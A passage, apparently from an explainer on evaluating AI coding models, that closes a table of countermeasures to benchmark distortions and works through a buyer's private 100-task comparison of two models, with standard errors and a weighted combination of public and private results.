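| The Ladder | No effect | No effect | Reduces | No effect | No effect |
| Equal preparation | No effect | Evens out | No effect | Reduces | No effect |
| Same harness for all models | No effect | No effect | No effect | Mostly removes | No effect |
| Penalties for wrong answers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Removes the reward for guessing |
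| Human review | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect | Reduces |
| Audit trail | Can reveal | Rarely reveals | Can reveal | Can reveal | Can reveal |

Practice on similar tasks is the hardest problem to deal with, because only giving every model the same preparation addresses it directly, and testers can rarely do that with commercial models. For a buyer, though, practice is a problem only if it doesn't help the model do the buyer's own work, and the buyer can test whether it does.

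### A buyer's test with 100 private tasks

Suppose a software company is choosing between two coding models. On a public test of 500 tasks, model A scores 78% and model B scores 75%. The company decides to test both on its own work, as Epoch AI did with six models in November 2026. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six, including the two that led Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the organisation's standard for employees.

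The company picks 100 tasks at random from those its programmers finished in the past three months. Choosing them by hand could favour unusually neat or interesting ones. It restores the code to its state before each task and deletes the later history, so that neither model can look up the finished work. Before running the test, it sets the same spending limit for both models and decides what counts as an acceptable answer. It also gets a written promise from both suppliers not to train on the tasks.

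Each model attempts every task once, and programmers judge the 200 answers without knowing which model wrote them. If each answer takes half an hour to review and a programmer's time costs $250 an hour, the review costs $25,000. The results are:

| | B acceptable | B not acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| A acceptable | 48 | 12 |
| A not acceptable | 18 | 22 |

Model A succeeds on 60 tasks and model B on 66, so B leads by 6 points. Only the 30 tasks on which the models differ affect this lead. Its standard error is

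√(18 + 12 − (18 − 12)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 0.054, or 5.4 points.

The 95% interval runs from a 5-point lead for A to a 17-point lead for B, so a hundred tasks are too few to reliably detect a 3-point difference. If the models continued to get different results on 30% of tasks, the company would need about 2,600 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a real 3-point gap. Repeating the same 100 tasks would reduce the effect of chance in single attempts, but not the effect of which tasks the company happened to pick.

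The company still has to choose, and the right estimate depends on how far it trusts the public test. If the models also differ on 30% of the public tasks, A's 3-point lead there has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The company can combine the two leads by weighting each by 1 divided by its squared standard error. To allow for preparation and for differences between the public tasks and its own work, it can add to the uncertainty of the public result before combining them:

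| How the company treats the public result | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| It measures the same difference as the private test | A leads by 1.5 points |
| It could typically be off by a further 5 points | B leads by 1.6 points |
| It is irrelevant | B leads by 6 points |

Under the middle assumption, B has about a two in three chance of being better for the company's work. That is a weak reason to prefer B, and a modest difference in price or speed could outweigh it. The test is more informative about large differences. Model A is unlikely to be more than about 5 points better on this work, so the company shouldn't pay much more for A because of its public score.
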